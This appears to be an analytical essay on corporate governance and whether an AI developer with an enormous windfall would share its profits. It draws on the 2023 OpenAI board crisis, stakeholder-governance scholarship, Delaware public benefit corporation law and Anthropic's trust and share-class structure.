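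In 2026 a jury heard Musk's lawsuit accusing OpenAI's leaders of betraying its charitable mission, and witnesses disagreed about whether the mission had needed so much money. OpenAI played recorded testimony from Tasha McCauley, a former director, and Mira Murati, its former chief technology officer, to show that the company's leaders had thought massive outside investment necessary (The American Bazaar, 2026). Another witness, Campbell, accepted that commercial AI products need a great deal of computing power but said that it was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission" (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). Both sides could be right if OpenAI needed the money to compete with other companies but could have served the public for less.

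Investors usually ask for power in return for their money. Fan and Nguyen (2025), in *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*, explain that venture capital firms, which fund young companies, typically get seats on the board and often hold most of the votes. They can influence who manages the company and whether it is sold. At one startup, NetScaler, a single venture firm ended up with 60% of the company and the founder with 3%. If a company does badly and needs more money, new investors may insist on a new board.

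The pressure to raise capital is strongest before a company has much profit to share. A company making $1 trillion a year can pay for its own data centres, but it may have sold a majority of its votes years earlier, when it could not. The buyers can keep those votes, so the early need for capital affects the later decision about sharing profits mainly through who owns the votes by then.

### Rivals that give nothing away

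Hart and Zingales show that competition doesn't always drive out good behaviour, though people often say it does. Suppose a small firm can make 10 million units at $6 each by a dirty method or $8 each by a clean one. When the market price is $10, choosing the clean method costs its owners $20 million in profit. If competition pushes the price down to $7, the clean method loses money, so the firm must switch to the dirty method or close. But the dirty method now earns only $10 million, so closing on principle costs the owners half as much as staying clean did before.

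Hart and Zingales's example assumes many small firms and harm that does not depend on how much each produces. With only two firms, a scrupulous company that withdraws may leave the whole market to a rival that does more damage. Its shareholders then have to decide whether it is acceptable to do something bad because somebody else would do it anyway, a question Hart and Zingales leave open.

The leading AI developers are closer to the second case. Suppose the imagined company gives away $100 billion and its main rival spends the same on data centres. If the race is close, the rival may build the better system and take most of the future profits, so generous directors could conclude that they would be able to give more by waiting. This reasoning no longer holds once the company has more cash than it can usefully invest, or a lead that its rivals can't close.

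### Staff and suppliers who own part of the future profits

The term *amoral drift* originally described companies with many small shareholders, which OpenAI and Anthropic did not have when the *Harvard Law Review* published *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025). The chapter argues that the two companies had protected their missions from the wrong people. It warns about "superstakeholders", meaning employees and the large technology companies that supply the developers. Unlike ordinary investors, these groups can withhold labour or computing power that the company needs to survive.

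Young companies pay in shares because they lack cash and banks are reluctant to lend to them. Employees on a salary prefer a stable company, since they could lose their jobs if a gamble fails. Owning shares makes them more willing to take risks because they also gain if the gamble succeeds, and skilled AI researchers can easily find another job if it fails.

Employees' stakes can be large. In February 2024 OpenAI staff sold shares to the investment firm Thrive Capital at a price that valued the company at $80 billion, up from $29 billion the year before. (The chapter calls this an increase of nearly 300%, but it is about 176%.) The American Bazaar reports that Achiam, an OpenAI employee who testified in the Musk trial, confirmed that his stake was worth more than $10 million. If OpenAI permanently promised a tenth of its profits to charity, a stake of that size would lose about $1 million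 in value.

Microsoft was both an investor in OpenAI and a supplier to it. It had invested $13 billion, and observers believe a substantial part of this was credit for its cloud computing service. Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told an interviewer that losing access to Microsoft's servers would effectively paralyse OpenAI's work.

The chapter considers paying staff more shares if the company meets safety goals. But someone would have to measure safety, and such awards usually pay out after three years, while some harms could take decades to appear. A company could instead fund salaries by borrowing from investors who agree to forgo repayment if it meets its social goals, but few investors want such terms. The chapter concludes that people who take the risks seriously should not leave them to private companies.

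### The dismissal and return of Sam Altman

The chapter's main case is the week in November 2023 when OpenAI's board dismissed Altman and then took him back, a sequence Fan and Nguyen describe. The board belonged to the nonprofit that controlled the company, so it owed its duty to the nonprofit's charitable purpose, and investors could not vote it out.

- **17 November.** The board announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with it and dismissed him. It also removed Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, as chairman, and he resigned the same day.
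- **18 November.** Press reports said that the board wanted both men back, because of pressure from investors and employees.
- **20 November.** Microsoft announced that it would hire Altman and Brockman to lead a new laboratory. Nearly 670 of OpenAI's 700 employees signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the board reinstated both men and resigned. Microsoft had assured the staff that it had jobs for all of them.
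- **22 November.** Altman returned as chief executive. Of the directors who had removed him, only Adam D'Angelo stayed on the new board.

The employees had money at stake. Outside investors were withdrawing from deals to buy employees' shares and were considering valuing the company's shares at zero. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* suggests that the directors, with no shareholders to answer to and little contact with daily operations, misjudged how much power the staff and Microsoft had. The chapter presents this as speculation.

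It isn't clear that the directors were defending the mission against profit. One source at the time said Altman and Brockman, who favoured commercial products, were in conflict with colleagues who favoured the nonprofit's aims. But Helen Toner, one of the directors, later testified that there was no single cause and that the concerns were about Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight (Ortutay and O'Brien, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*, 2026). Murati testified that Altman created chaos and was at times deceptive (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust among*, 2026). Altman spoke of misunderstandings and denied trying to deceive the board (ABC7 News, *Musk v. Altman live updates*). The jury sided with Altman and OpenAI, and Musk said he would appeal (KTVU, *Live updates*, 2026), but the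 jury was not deciding why the board had acted.

The motives for bringing Altman back are just as uncertain. The employees' letter accused the directors of incompetence and of undermining the mission. Some signatories may have cared mostly about their shares, some about Altman or their colleagues, and many probably about all of these. Comparing the stakes of those who signed and those who didn't would hardly help, since only about 30 people did not sign.

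Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and director, is the best-documented case. The *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript* contains his sworn testimony from October 2025. He had considered replacing Altman for at least a year, and sent the independent directors a 52-page memo that accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying". Most of the evidence came from Murati, and he did not check it with the other people it named. He expected the staff not to feel strongly either way about the dismissal. Afterwards, executives told the board that OpenAI would be destroyed without Altman. Sutskever recalled Toner replying that destroying the company could be consistent with the mission. He disagreed, and later signed the letter calling for Altman's return.

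Sutskever testified at the trial that he changed sides to keep the company from being destroyed. In his deposition, he had said he wasn't worried about losing his shares. His stake was worth about $5 billion by November 2025, according to Republic World, so he is not a neutral witness on this point. But he had put that stake at risk by helping to remove Altman.

The directors looked for another way out that weekend by discussing a merger in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership. Sutskever opposed it and recalled that no other director did. But Anthropic raised practical obstacles, and the talks ended quickly.

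The episode is strong evidence that staff and a supplier acting together can defeat a board that no investor can remove, but much weaker evidence that they acted for money. The board also wasn't proposing to give any profits away, so the staff's reaction doesn't show how they would respond to a large donation. They might put up less resistance if a chief executive they trusted proposed it.

### What can push the other way

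A founder who keeps most of the votes can ignore bidders and impatient investors. Google and Facebook gave their founders this control through shares with extra votes. The protection is strongest when the company no longer needs to raise money, but it applies whatever the founder wants to do. Founder control can also outlast the founder. Altman testified that when OpenAI's co-founders asked Musk what would happen to his control of the company if he died, Musk said that perhaps it should pass to his children. Founders can instead leave a large block of shares to a charitable foundation, as the founder of the brewer Carlsberg did, or rely on outside trustees, as Anthropic does in part.

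Employees who care about the mission could use the same power that OpenAI's staff used in 2023 and refuse to work for a company that broke a promise to share its profits. A group of OpenAI's leaders did leave to found Anthropic. This threat is most credible when the staff are hard to replace, agree with each other and would not lose a fortune in shares by leaving. But it may fail when it is most needed, because the imagined company's AI could presumably do much of its engineers' work, and a mass resignation might barely slow it down. For the same reason, the staff could no longer force the company to put profit first, so the decision would rest with the directors and whoever holds the votes.

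Customers damaged Turing's reputation, and social media has made it easier for them to organise. They have the most influence when they can see what a company is doing and can buy from someone else, so they would have little influence over a company whose AI had no close substitute. Governments can do more, because they can regulate, refuse to buy, or threaten a tax that would cost the company more than giving. Microsoft, for example, gave up its observer's seat on OpenAI's board because of antitrust concerns.

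Some shareholders also want restraint. *The New Corporate Governance* (Hart and Zingales, 2022) describes a dramatic rise in shareholder pressure over environmental and social issues, sometimes for actions that may lower a company's market value. Voting on such issues avoids the problem that led Anna to sell, because she votes as if her vote decided the outcome. She would still vote against a plain gift from the company if she thought she could make the same donation herself.

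## Stakeholder governance as an answer

Stakeholder governance means running a company for employees, customers, suppliers, communities and others as well as shareholders. It would therefore replace premise 2's single aim of value for shareholders. Some versions would let an AI company's board share a windfall at shareholders' expense. But American directors who have already had that freedom seem to have made little use of it.

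### What directors would aim at

Supporters of stakeholder governance often leave it unclear whether serving stakeholders is a way of making money or a goal in itself. Bebchuk and Tallarita (2021), in *The Illusory Promise of Stakeholder Governance*, separate these two positions and reject both. They are law professors at Harvard who want companies to treat outsiders better but think legislation is the way to achieve it.

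In the instrumental version, directors look after stakeholders because this makes the shares more valuable in the long run. British company law works roughly this way. The imagined AI company could spend $10 billion retraining workers it had displaced if it expected this to prevent a law that would cost it more. Bebchuk and Tallarita argue that this is ordinary shareholder value under a more attractive name, since directors would make exactly the same decisions under either. Even Milton Friedman accepted that a company might pay for local amenities to attract staff.

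The finance scholar Alex Edmans replied that effects on stakeholders are uncertain and hard to measure, so directors may need a reminder to consider them. Bebchuk and Tallarita answered that the value of a brand is also hard to measure, yet nobody wants to list brands in a statement of corporate purpose. A reminder might improve some decisions, but it could not justify a gift that directors expect to cost the company more than it ever brings in.

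The pluralistic version treats the welfare of each group as an end in itself. Directors could give away $100 billion because the recipients need it, even though the shares would be worth less. Many American states, though not Delaware, allow something like this through constituency statutes, which let directors consider groups other than shareholders. Most of the statutes date from the 1980s and early 1990s, and company managers lobbied for them, partly to protect themselves from hostile takeovers.

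Hart and Zingales propose a third aim, shareholder welfare. Directors would still serve only shareholders, but they would consider everything shareholders care about, not just the share price. Hart and Zingales ask why a person who would spend $100 of her own money to prevent $120 of pollution wouldn't want a company she partly owns to do the same. Nobody objects when the sole owner of a company tells its directors to put something ahead of profit. The only difference Hart and Zingales see in a company with many owners is that it is harder to find out what the owners want, and they would use shareholder votes to find out.

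Anna's vote for the clean company shows how this could work. Suppose that limiting what customers do with its AI would cost the imagined company $100 billion a year and prevent $150 billion of harm to outsiders. Shareholders who count a dollar of harm as a loss of more than 67 cents would vote for the limits, which would pass if those shareholders held most of the shares.

Anna would still vote against a plain gift, but the result could change if shareholders believed that a dollar does three times as much good for a poor person as for them. Anyone who gave the poor person's good more than a third of the weight they gave their own would then vote for the gift. The model leaves this out because it measures everything in money. A vote would also commit the other owners' money, which a private donation can't do.

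The goal of maximizing shareholder welfare could in principle justify a costly gift, but it gives a board better grounds for refusing a harmful sale. It also weights preferences by the number of shares held, and share ownership is very unequal. Someone who owns no stock would benefit only if shareholders cared about her.

Shareholders have not always been able to put such questions to a vote. In 1951 a federal court let the bus company Greyhound exclude a shareholder's proposal to desegregate its buses, on the grounds that it was not a proper subject for shareholders. Regulators relaxed the rule in the late 1970s for matters with significant policy implications, but shareholders and companies were still fighting over its limits in court when Hart and Zingales wrote.

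### The case for serving other groups

Margaret Blair and Lynn Stout made one of the best-known arguments for the pluralistic version in 1999. Their argument begins with the fact that the effort people put into a company is often worth less elsewhere. An engineer might spend five years learning systems that no other employer uses. Her contract cannot cover everything that may happen later, so the company could take advantage of her by holding down her pay. If she expects that, she will learn less, and the company will be worse off.

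Blair and Stout's solution is a board that stands above all the groups that contribute, including shareholders, and divides what they produce together. The board must give each group enough to keep it in the team. It may divide the rest in many ways, and Blair and Stout oppose any fixed rule for doing so. If the imagined company could keep its investors, staff and suppliers for far less than it earns, such a board would have hundreds of billions of dollars a year to allocate as it saw fit.

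Colin Mayer of Oxford believes the purpose of business is to find profitable solutions to the problems of people and the planet, so he wants the law to require directors to balance the interests of stakeholders and shareholders. Leo Strine wants the same requirement, despite his reading of current Delaware law.

Bebchuk and Tallarita object that none of these writers explains how to balance the interests of different groups. Those interests often conflict, even at a well-run company. A profitable firm that already pays enough to attract good staff could nearly always pay them more and cut its dividend. Directors would have to decide how much weight to give the staff, and how to compare money with things like psychological well-being or a warmer climate.

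Mayer replied that people who run companies often face hard choices without clear answers. Bebchuk and Tallarita accept this, but they raise the difficulty to show that the outcome depends on how directors use their discretion, and they think a legal requirement would change little. Mayer and Strine would both keep the business judgment rule, so courts would not check whether a board had balanced the interests well.

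### The Business Roundtable statement

The Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives of large American companies, declared in 1997 that directors' paramount duty was to shareholders. In August 2019 it replaced that declaration with a "fundamental commitment to all of our stakeholders", which 181 chief executives initially signed. Their companies included Apple, Amazon and Walmart, and the listed ones were together worth more than $13 trillion. Many newspapers described the new statement as a turning point.

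The signatories promised to pay employees fairly and to deal fairly and ethically with suppliers. They did not say whether they would ever do so at shareholders' expense. In a note a few days later, the Roundtable accepted that stakeholders' interests may compete in the short term but called them "inseparable in the long term". If that were true, a company that maximised long-term shareholder value would already be doing the best it could for everyone, so the new commitment would change nothing.

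To look for signs that the companies planned to change, Bebchuk and Tallarita wrote to the press offices of 173 signatories and asked who had approved the decision to sign. Of the 48 that gave a clear answer, 47 said the chief executive had, and one said the board had. Boards normally vote on major changes of strategy, so the two concluded that the chief executives did not regard the statement as a major change.

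The survey has a response rate of 28%, and the companies that didn't answer may differ from those that did. But the Roundtable's president, Joshua Bolten, more or less confirmed the conclusion. He told the *Financial Times* that most signatories believed they were already running their companies this way, and asked why they would need their boards' approval. He added that the statement also expressed an aspiration to do more. JPMorgan Chase's chief executive chaired the Roundtable. When a shareholder asked the bank's directors to report on the changes needed to implement the statement, the bank likewise answered that it had followed these principles all along.

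Bebchuk and Tallarita also read the signatories' corporate governance guidelines, which boards usually approve and often set out what directors should aim for. They describe in detail the 20 American listed companies whose chief executives sat on the Roundtable's board. By September 2020, 13 months after the statement, ten of the 20 had amended their guidelines. Nine of those ten left the passages on corporate purpose unchanged, and some of these nine still told directors to maximise shareholder value or to act solely in shareholders' interests. The tenth, S&P Global, added that attending to other stakeholders advances the interests of shareholders, which is the instrumental version. Two other companies, Cummins and International Paper, had language closer to the pluralistic version, but they had adopted it long before 2019 and taken it partly from constituency statutes in their home states.

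This is good evidence that the signatories didn't intend to put anyone ahead of shareholders. It is weaker evidence about how they treat people, because guidelines are legal documents, and a company may word them cautiously while behaving generously. About 70% of the American signatories were Delaware corporations, whose lawyers had good reason not to write down any aim other than serving shareholders.

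### How boards are paid and chosen

Bebchuk and Tallarita expect directors to favour shareholders even where the law allows them to do otherwise. Only shareholders elect directors, and companies pay directors largely in shares. At the 20 companies, outside directors received on average about $183,000 in shares and $136,000 in cash in 2018. Chief executives received about $12.2 million in shares and share options, and 91% of their total pay depended on performance. Only three of the 20 tied the chief executive's bonus to a measured result for stakeholders. At Marriott, employee satisfaction scores determined 1% of the chief executive's pay and guest satisfaction scores determined 2%.

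These figures seem less persuasive when the windfall is very large. Suppose a director of the imagined company has kept five years of such awards, worth about $913,000, and the company is worth $20 trillion. A single gift of $100 billion would reduce the company's value by 0.5% and cost the director less than $5,000. A permanent promise to give away a tenth of all profits would cost the same director about $91,000. A chief executive with five years of average awards would lose about $300,000 from the single gift and $6.1 million from the promise. The losses could be larger if investors sold because they feared more gifts. Even so, an outside director's shares alone seem too weak a reason to refuse a single gift of that size.

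The threat to directors' careers may matter more. In 1990 Pennsylvania passed a law that shielded companies from takeovers but let each board opt out. Coles and Hoi, in a study that Bebchuk and Tallarita cite, found that outside directors whose boards gave up some or all of the protection were three times as likely to gain another directorship over the next three years as those whose boards kept it all. The boards that opted out may have differed in other ways, so this doesn't prove that pleasing shareholders led to the later appointments. The threat would be weak at a company whose founder controls the votes and wants to share the gains.

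### What directors bargained for when they sold their companies

Bebchuk, Tallarita and Kobi Kastiel studied what directors did when the law let them help stakeholders. They read the terms and negotiating history of more than 100 sales of sizeable listed companies to private equity firms between 2000 and 2019, all in states with constituency statutes. Private equity firms buy companies to resell them at a profit, and they often have strong reasons to cut jobs.

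Shareholders received well above the earlier market price of their shares. Executives and directors gained on their own shares, frequently secured extra payments, and often arranged to keep their jobs. They almost never obtained limits on the buyer's freedom to dismiss employees, and employees had no right to enforce the few limits that existed. Some buyers promised to keep the headquarters where it was or to continue local philanthropy, but in vague terms that nobody outside the deal could enforce. The study found no difference between statutes that allowed directors to consider stakeholders and those that required it.

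This evidence supports the motivational form of the argument that firms will keep the gains, in which directors won't share even when they may. A Delaware board that sells a company for cash must seek the best price, so its failure to protect workers could simply reflect the law. But these boards had legal permission to give other groups some weight and still negotiated mostly for shareholders and themselves.

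The study has limits, though. Directors who cared most about their employees may have refused to sell to private equity at all, which would leave their companies out of the sample. A sale is also an unusual moment, because shareholders can compare the price with other offers, and protecting workers probably lowers what a buyer will pay. The terms of a deal don't show how many people the buyer later dismissed. None of these companies had profits so large that its board could give away a substantial sum and still leave shareholders richer than they had ever expected.

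### Replies to Bebchuk and Tallarita

Mayer suggested that the directors in these deals were following the pro-shareholder norms of their time, and that norms can change. He and Strine both expect that a legal duty to stakeholders would change them. Bebchuk and Tallarita looked separately at the most recent deals, made when talk of stakeholders was widespread, and found no more protection for stakeholders than in earlier deals. They also doubt that a norm can last if pay and elections work against it.

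Later events partly support that doubt. In January 2020 Larry Fink, the head of the investment company BlackRock, urged chief executives to commit to serving all stakeholders. According to *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a strong backlash then led many companies to retreat from their environmental and social commitments. By March 2023 Fink was saying that BlackRock was not the "environmental police".

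Other defenders, among them the lawyers William Savitt and Aneil Kovvali, think Bebchuk and Tallarita rely too heavily on shareholder value, which has guided companies for decades. That complaint is reasonable against anyone who relies on shareholder value alone, but Bebchuk and Tallarita want labour laws, consumer regulation and carbon taxes to protect outsiders. They fear that promises from chief executives will make legislators less willing to act.

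That fear is a prediction, and some of the Roundtable's own conduct counts against it. Two of the four examples it gave of how companies would meet their commitments were requests for government action, including a higher federal minimum wage. For an AI windfall, the equivalent worry is that a company's promise to share might weaken support for a tax that would have raised more.

Hart and Zingales are less hopeful about legislation and regard shareholder action as a reasonable substitute where political change is hard to achieve. But the same opponents may block both. Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk*, cite Mark Roe's argument that the political forces that stopped progressive laws in the United States also stopped shareholders who tried to push companies in the same direction.

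### Is the general public a stakeholder?

Most arguments for stakeholder governance concern people who deal with the company, such as employees and suppliers. The principle that superintelligence should benefit all of humanity also covers everyone else, including a farmer in Malawi who has never used the imagined company's AI, worked for the company or sold it anything.

The farmer has a weak claim to the surplus under Blair and Stout's theory, because she contributed nothing that the company needs to keep. A board could follow the theory and divide the surplus among the company's engineers, its chip suppliers and the firm that runs its data centres. At an AI company, some of these groups are already rich and may also hold shares. Stakeholder governance could then move hundreds of billions of dollars away from shareholders without any of it reaching the farmer.

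R. Edward Freeman's definition of a stakeholder, which is standard in management research, includes her. It covers anyone who can affect the company's purpose or is affected by the company's pursuit of it. She qualifies if the AI changes crop prices or exposes everyone to a risk of catastrophe. So does nearly everybody else, including employees of rival companies that the AI puts out of business. A definition this wide gives directors little help in deciding whom to pay first.

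American statutes fall between these positions. Bebchuk and Tallarita counted 32 constituency statutes in force in December 2019. Employees and customers were each mentioned in 31 of them, local communities in 22, and society in only 13. Twelve referred to the economy of the state or the nation. Fourteen allowed directors to consider groups or factors that the statute did not name. A board in a more permissive state could probably consider a foreign farmer's interests, but it would have no duty to help her, and she could not sue if it didn't.

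Fried and Reiter distinguish the goal of benefiting society from that of serving traditional stakeholders. OpenAI and Anthropic have both adopted the wider goal, as their missions are to ensure that AI benefits humanity. Fried and Reiter argue that such a goal is too open-ended for a company to reward people for achieving it. A company can measure profit every quarter, but two directors could sincerely disagree about whether a new product had benefited humanity.

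The difficulty is greatest for decisions about power and smaller for decisions about money, where a board can name the recipients and the amount. If the board commits to sending $100 billion a year to the world's poorest people, an accountant can check whether the money arrived.

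## Public benefit corporations and trustees who can overrule investors

A public benefit corporation, or PBC, is a for-profit company whose directors must weigh the public's interests alongside shareholders' financial interests. The board of a Delaware PBC could probably give away half of a windfall because other people need it more, which an ordinary board could not safely do. But the law does not require the board to give anything away, so the outcome depends on who chooses the directors. At Anthropic, which is a PBC, trustees with no financial stake in the company choose most of the directors.

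### What the Delaware statute permits

Delaware has allowed companies to form as public benefit corporations since August 2013, according to Klinger-Wilensky and DiVincenzo in *Public Benefit Corporations (DE)*. The statute, in the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations*, requires directors to balance the stockholders' financial interests, the best interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and a specific public benefit named in the company's charter. It does not specify how much weight each should get. A decision satisfies the directors' duties if it is informed, they have no personal stake in it, and it is not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve".

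Suppose the imagined company, which earns $1 trillion a year in profit, is a PBC, and its directors write in their minutes that humanity has a better claim to $500 billion of it than the shareholders do. Directors of an ordinary corporation would be admitting that they had pursued the wrong objective, but PBC directors are required to balance shareholders' interests against others', and here the shareholders keep the remaining $500 billion. The board would probably win in court, although no precedent involves a gift of that size. A board that gave away the entire profit every year would have more trouble showing that it had balanced shareholders' interests against anyone else's.

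Under its charter, Anthropic's purpose is to build and maintain advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. Spending on safety clearly fits that purpose. A cash gift to farmers in Malawi fits less well, and the board might have to justify it by arguing that the company's AI materially affects them.

The balancing duty has no exception for a sale, so a PBC's board could apparently turn down $10 trillion from a bidder who promised the public nothing and accept $9 trillion from one who promised it half of future profits.

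Directors of a PBC also face less risk of paying damages. An exculpation clause does not cover bad faith or disloyalty, but under the PBC statute, failing to balance competing interests is neither. This applies only if the directors have no conflict of interest and the charter does not say otherwise. A director of an ordinary corporation who knowingly put the public first would lack that protection under the reasoning in *McRitchie*.

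The same rules protect directors who share nothing. OpenAI started as a nonprofit and became a PBC in 2025. In *The Inverted Benefit Corporation* (abstract on LexBlog), Andrew Muchin Goldblatt of UCLA argues that in its case, rules meant to protect directors who depart from profit now protect directors who depart from the mission. He also argues that when the public purpose is broad, a court has no benchmark for judging how directors balance it against profit.

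Only shareholders can sue over the balance, and they must hold at least 2% of the company's shares or, if the company is listed on a national exchange, $2 million worth of shares if that is less. At Anthropic's listing price, 2% would have cost about $22 billion, but a wealthy person who wanted the company to share more could buy about 24,100 shares for $2 million and sue. She would almost certainly lose, because many sensible people would approve of a board's decision to reinvest all its profit in better or safer AI. The farmer could not sue at all, because under the statute directors owe no duty to the people the company is meant to benefit.

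A PBC must also report to its stockholders at least every two years on the goals it has set, how it measures progress and how well it has done. It only has to publish the report if its charter or bylaws require it.

A PBC can also give up its status. Delaware at first required the holders of two-thirds of the stock to approve this, and Justia's *Subchapter XV Public Benefit Corporations* (2017) still lists a section on the votes required. The legislature removed that rule in 2020. Now the board proposes a change to the charter and the holders of a majority of the voting stock approve it, unless the company has set a higher threshold. Where investors hold the votes and elect the directors, the company therefore keeps its public purpose only as long as most of them want it.

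Anthropic acknowledges in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* that the public benefit corporation form lets directors consider the public's interests but does not make them accountable to the public or give them an incentive to serve it.

### Anthropic's five classes of shares

Anthropic listed on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 at $83 a share, which valued its outstanding shares at about $1.1 trillion. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the draft prospectus filed on 26 October, describes five classes of shares.

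| Class | Main holders | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and the founders | One per share, together 49.9% of general votes | Yes |
| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |
| F (one share) | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of general votes | No |
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors | No |
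| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |

The trust elects four of the seven directors, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). A general vote fills the other three seats, and the founders' 50.1% decides that vote, so public investors can't elect anyone without them. In September, Anthropic asked its existing shareholders to approve the founders' voting control, according to The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*.

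Each founder has one vote on how to use the Class F share, so four of the seven can usually direct it. If no majority agrees, the share's votes follow how Class A holders voted, as Lichtenberg (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. New share sales cannot dilute the 50.1%, and the founders keep it even if they give away most of their stock, as each has pledged to do.

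The seven founders together also held about 1.7 billion Class A shares, including some stock options, according to figures in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. At $83 a share, their stake was worth about $141 billion, or roughly an eighth of the company. If Anthropic gave away $100 billion, the founders would bear about $13 billion of the cost and other owners about $87 billion.

The founders' control through the Class F share ends some time after they leave, whereas the trust's share has no expiry date. If fewer than three eligible founders remain for 90 consecutive days, a further 450-day period begins, after which the company takes back the Class F share without paying for it, according to Libnanews' *Anthropic*. Class A holders would then elect the minority of directors. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* adds that the board would divide into three groups serving staggered three-year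 terms, which would slow down anyone trying to replace it.

The trust has five seats, four of which were filled in October 2026. Its chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative and was a managing director of the charity evaluator GiveWell. The others were Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank, Ben Bernanke, the former Federal Reserve chairman, and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks they look like a body for good governance, not AI safety. That may make them less able to judge dangerous models, but Shah's experience, at least, would help in deciding how to give away large sums of money.

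### Who could block or force a large gift

Suppose Anthropic one day earns $1 trillion a year, and a director proposes sending $100 billion to the world's poorest people. The proposal needs four of the board's seven votes. The four directors whom the trust elected could approve the gift over the founders' objection, or block it even if the founders wanted it.

The trustees cannot tell those directors how to vote. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that the prospectus gives the trust no authority over strategy or daily management. The trust also cannot dismiss the chief executive directly, but it can remove directors who oppose the gift and elect others who seem likely to support it. The new directors would still have to weigh the shareholders' interests, and they might change their minds after seeing the accounts.

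The founders are one seat short of a majority on the board, but they run the company and know far more about it than an outside director. Daniela Amodei, the president and a founder, also sits on the board committee that handles nominations. Nasdaq normally requires independent directors to handle nominations but exempts companies with a controlling holder. The founders could therefore do a lot to persuade or discourage the trust's directors before any vote.

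Public shareholders could sue if they held $2 million of stock, but they would probably lose. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* quotes a warning in the filing that Anthropic may make decisions that hurt investors financially, even over the long term, and reduce the value of their shares. Investors who read that before buying could hardly claim that a large gift surprised them.

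A permanent promise would need wider agreement than a single gift. The board would have to propose, and the shareholders approve, a charter amendment requiring Anthropic to give away half its profits above some level. The trust's directors could block it on the board, and the founders could block it in the shareholder vote. Once it was in place, though, repealing it would require both groups to agree.

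While Anthropic needs investors' money, they also have influence that doesn't depend on votes. The Tech Portal reports that Anthropic had committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing power and infrastructure, with about $70 billion due within 12 months. It held about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September. It raised about $117 billion more around the listing, including about $12 billion from extra shares that the underwriters bought, as Anthropic (2026) announced when the offering closed. If Anthropic has to raise more money just after its board announces a $100 billion gift, it can expect worse terms. A company earning $1 trillion a year could ignore this, but Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter of 2026.

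### The investors' failsafe before and after the listing

Before the listing, a supermajority of stockholders could amend the trust arrangement without the trustees' consent. The required supermajority would grow as the company's technology became more powerful. In Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), the trust's designers called the amendment power a "failsafe" that protected stockholders against the trustees' actions.

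Critics thought it might make the trust useless. AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* criticized Anthropic for not publishing the details or showing that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked. In November 2023, Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, assured worried investors and clients that what had just happened at OpenAI could not happen at Anthropic (Time's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes*).

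The November revisions to the prospectus kept the trust's majority on the board and the founders' 50.1%. That percentage matters for the failsafe because outside shareholders cannot win even a simple majority of a general vote without the founders. Libnanews reports that the final prospectus gives the trust's share its own conditions for amendment, and Mowshowitz concluded from the October filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. It seems the trust can still be overruled after the listing, but insiders now hold that power instead of investors.

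This makes the trust safer from a hostile investor than it was in 2023, but it may not make a large gift more likely. Employees vote on limited matters through shares with no claim on profits, but many also own ordinary shares, so they would pay for part of any gift. Founders who have pledged most of their wealth to charity might prefer to choose the causes themselves.

The founders and employees could also weaken the trust without ending the company's public purpose. KSL reports that if the trust's share passed to someone not committed to the mission, directors would still have to follow the public benefit provisions. But those provisions would let directors chosen by that person decide the size of any gift.

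### Too little or too much

Fried and Reiter use the term "mission guardians" for people such as Anthropic's trustees, whom investors do not appoint and who can put the mission before profit. Fried and Reiter accept the usual criticism that guardians can do too little because they give in to pressures that favour profit, but argue that guardians may also do too much. Investors cannot replace them, and nobody can reward them for success when the goal is as vague as benefiting society. Guardians may therefore hurt investors and also set back the mission they are supposed to protect, which Fried and Reiter call "double trouble". Their main example is the ice cream company Ben & Jerry's.

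Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield founded Ben & Jerry's in Vermont in 1978, and it became known for its progressive politics. They sold shares to Vermont residents in 1984 but kept control through shares with extra votes. When the consumer goods company Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed that it would control operations and finances, but that a separate Ben & Jerry's board could overrule it to protect the social mission and the integrity of the brand. Independent directors who chose their own successors dominated that board.

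For about two decades, Unilever and the Ben & Jerry's board settled their disagreements in private. Then in July 2021 the board, chaired by Anuradha Mittal, decided, over Unilever's objections, to announce that Ben & Jerry's would not renew the licence of the company that sold its ice cream in Israel. The directors said these sales were inconsistent with the social mission.

Opponents of the decision boycotted Ben & Jerry's and Unilever, several American states sold their Unilever securities, and an activist investor intervened. The dispute led to several legal proceedings in the United States and Israel, three of them between Unilever and the independent directors. During the dispute, Unilever's chief executive resigned and the company lost billions of dollars in market value, far more than Ben & Jerry's was worth.

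The directors did not get what they wanted either. In 2022, before the licence ran out, Unilever responded to a campaign to end sales in Israel and the territories it controls by giving the Israeli company everything it needed to sell the ice cream there in perpetuity. In 2025 Unilever moved its ice cream businesses into a separate company, so the board's decisions can no longer hurt Unilever.

Fried and Reiter count the firing of Sam Altman in November 2023 as a second case of "double trouble". The directors who fired him put OpenAI and its investors at risk, all but one of them lost their seats, and safety-minded researchers later left to start possible competitors.

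### The "kill switch" and a sample of three

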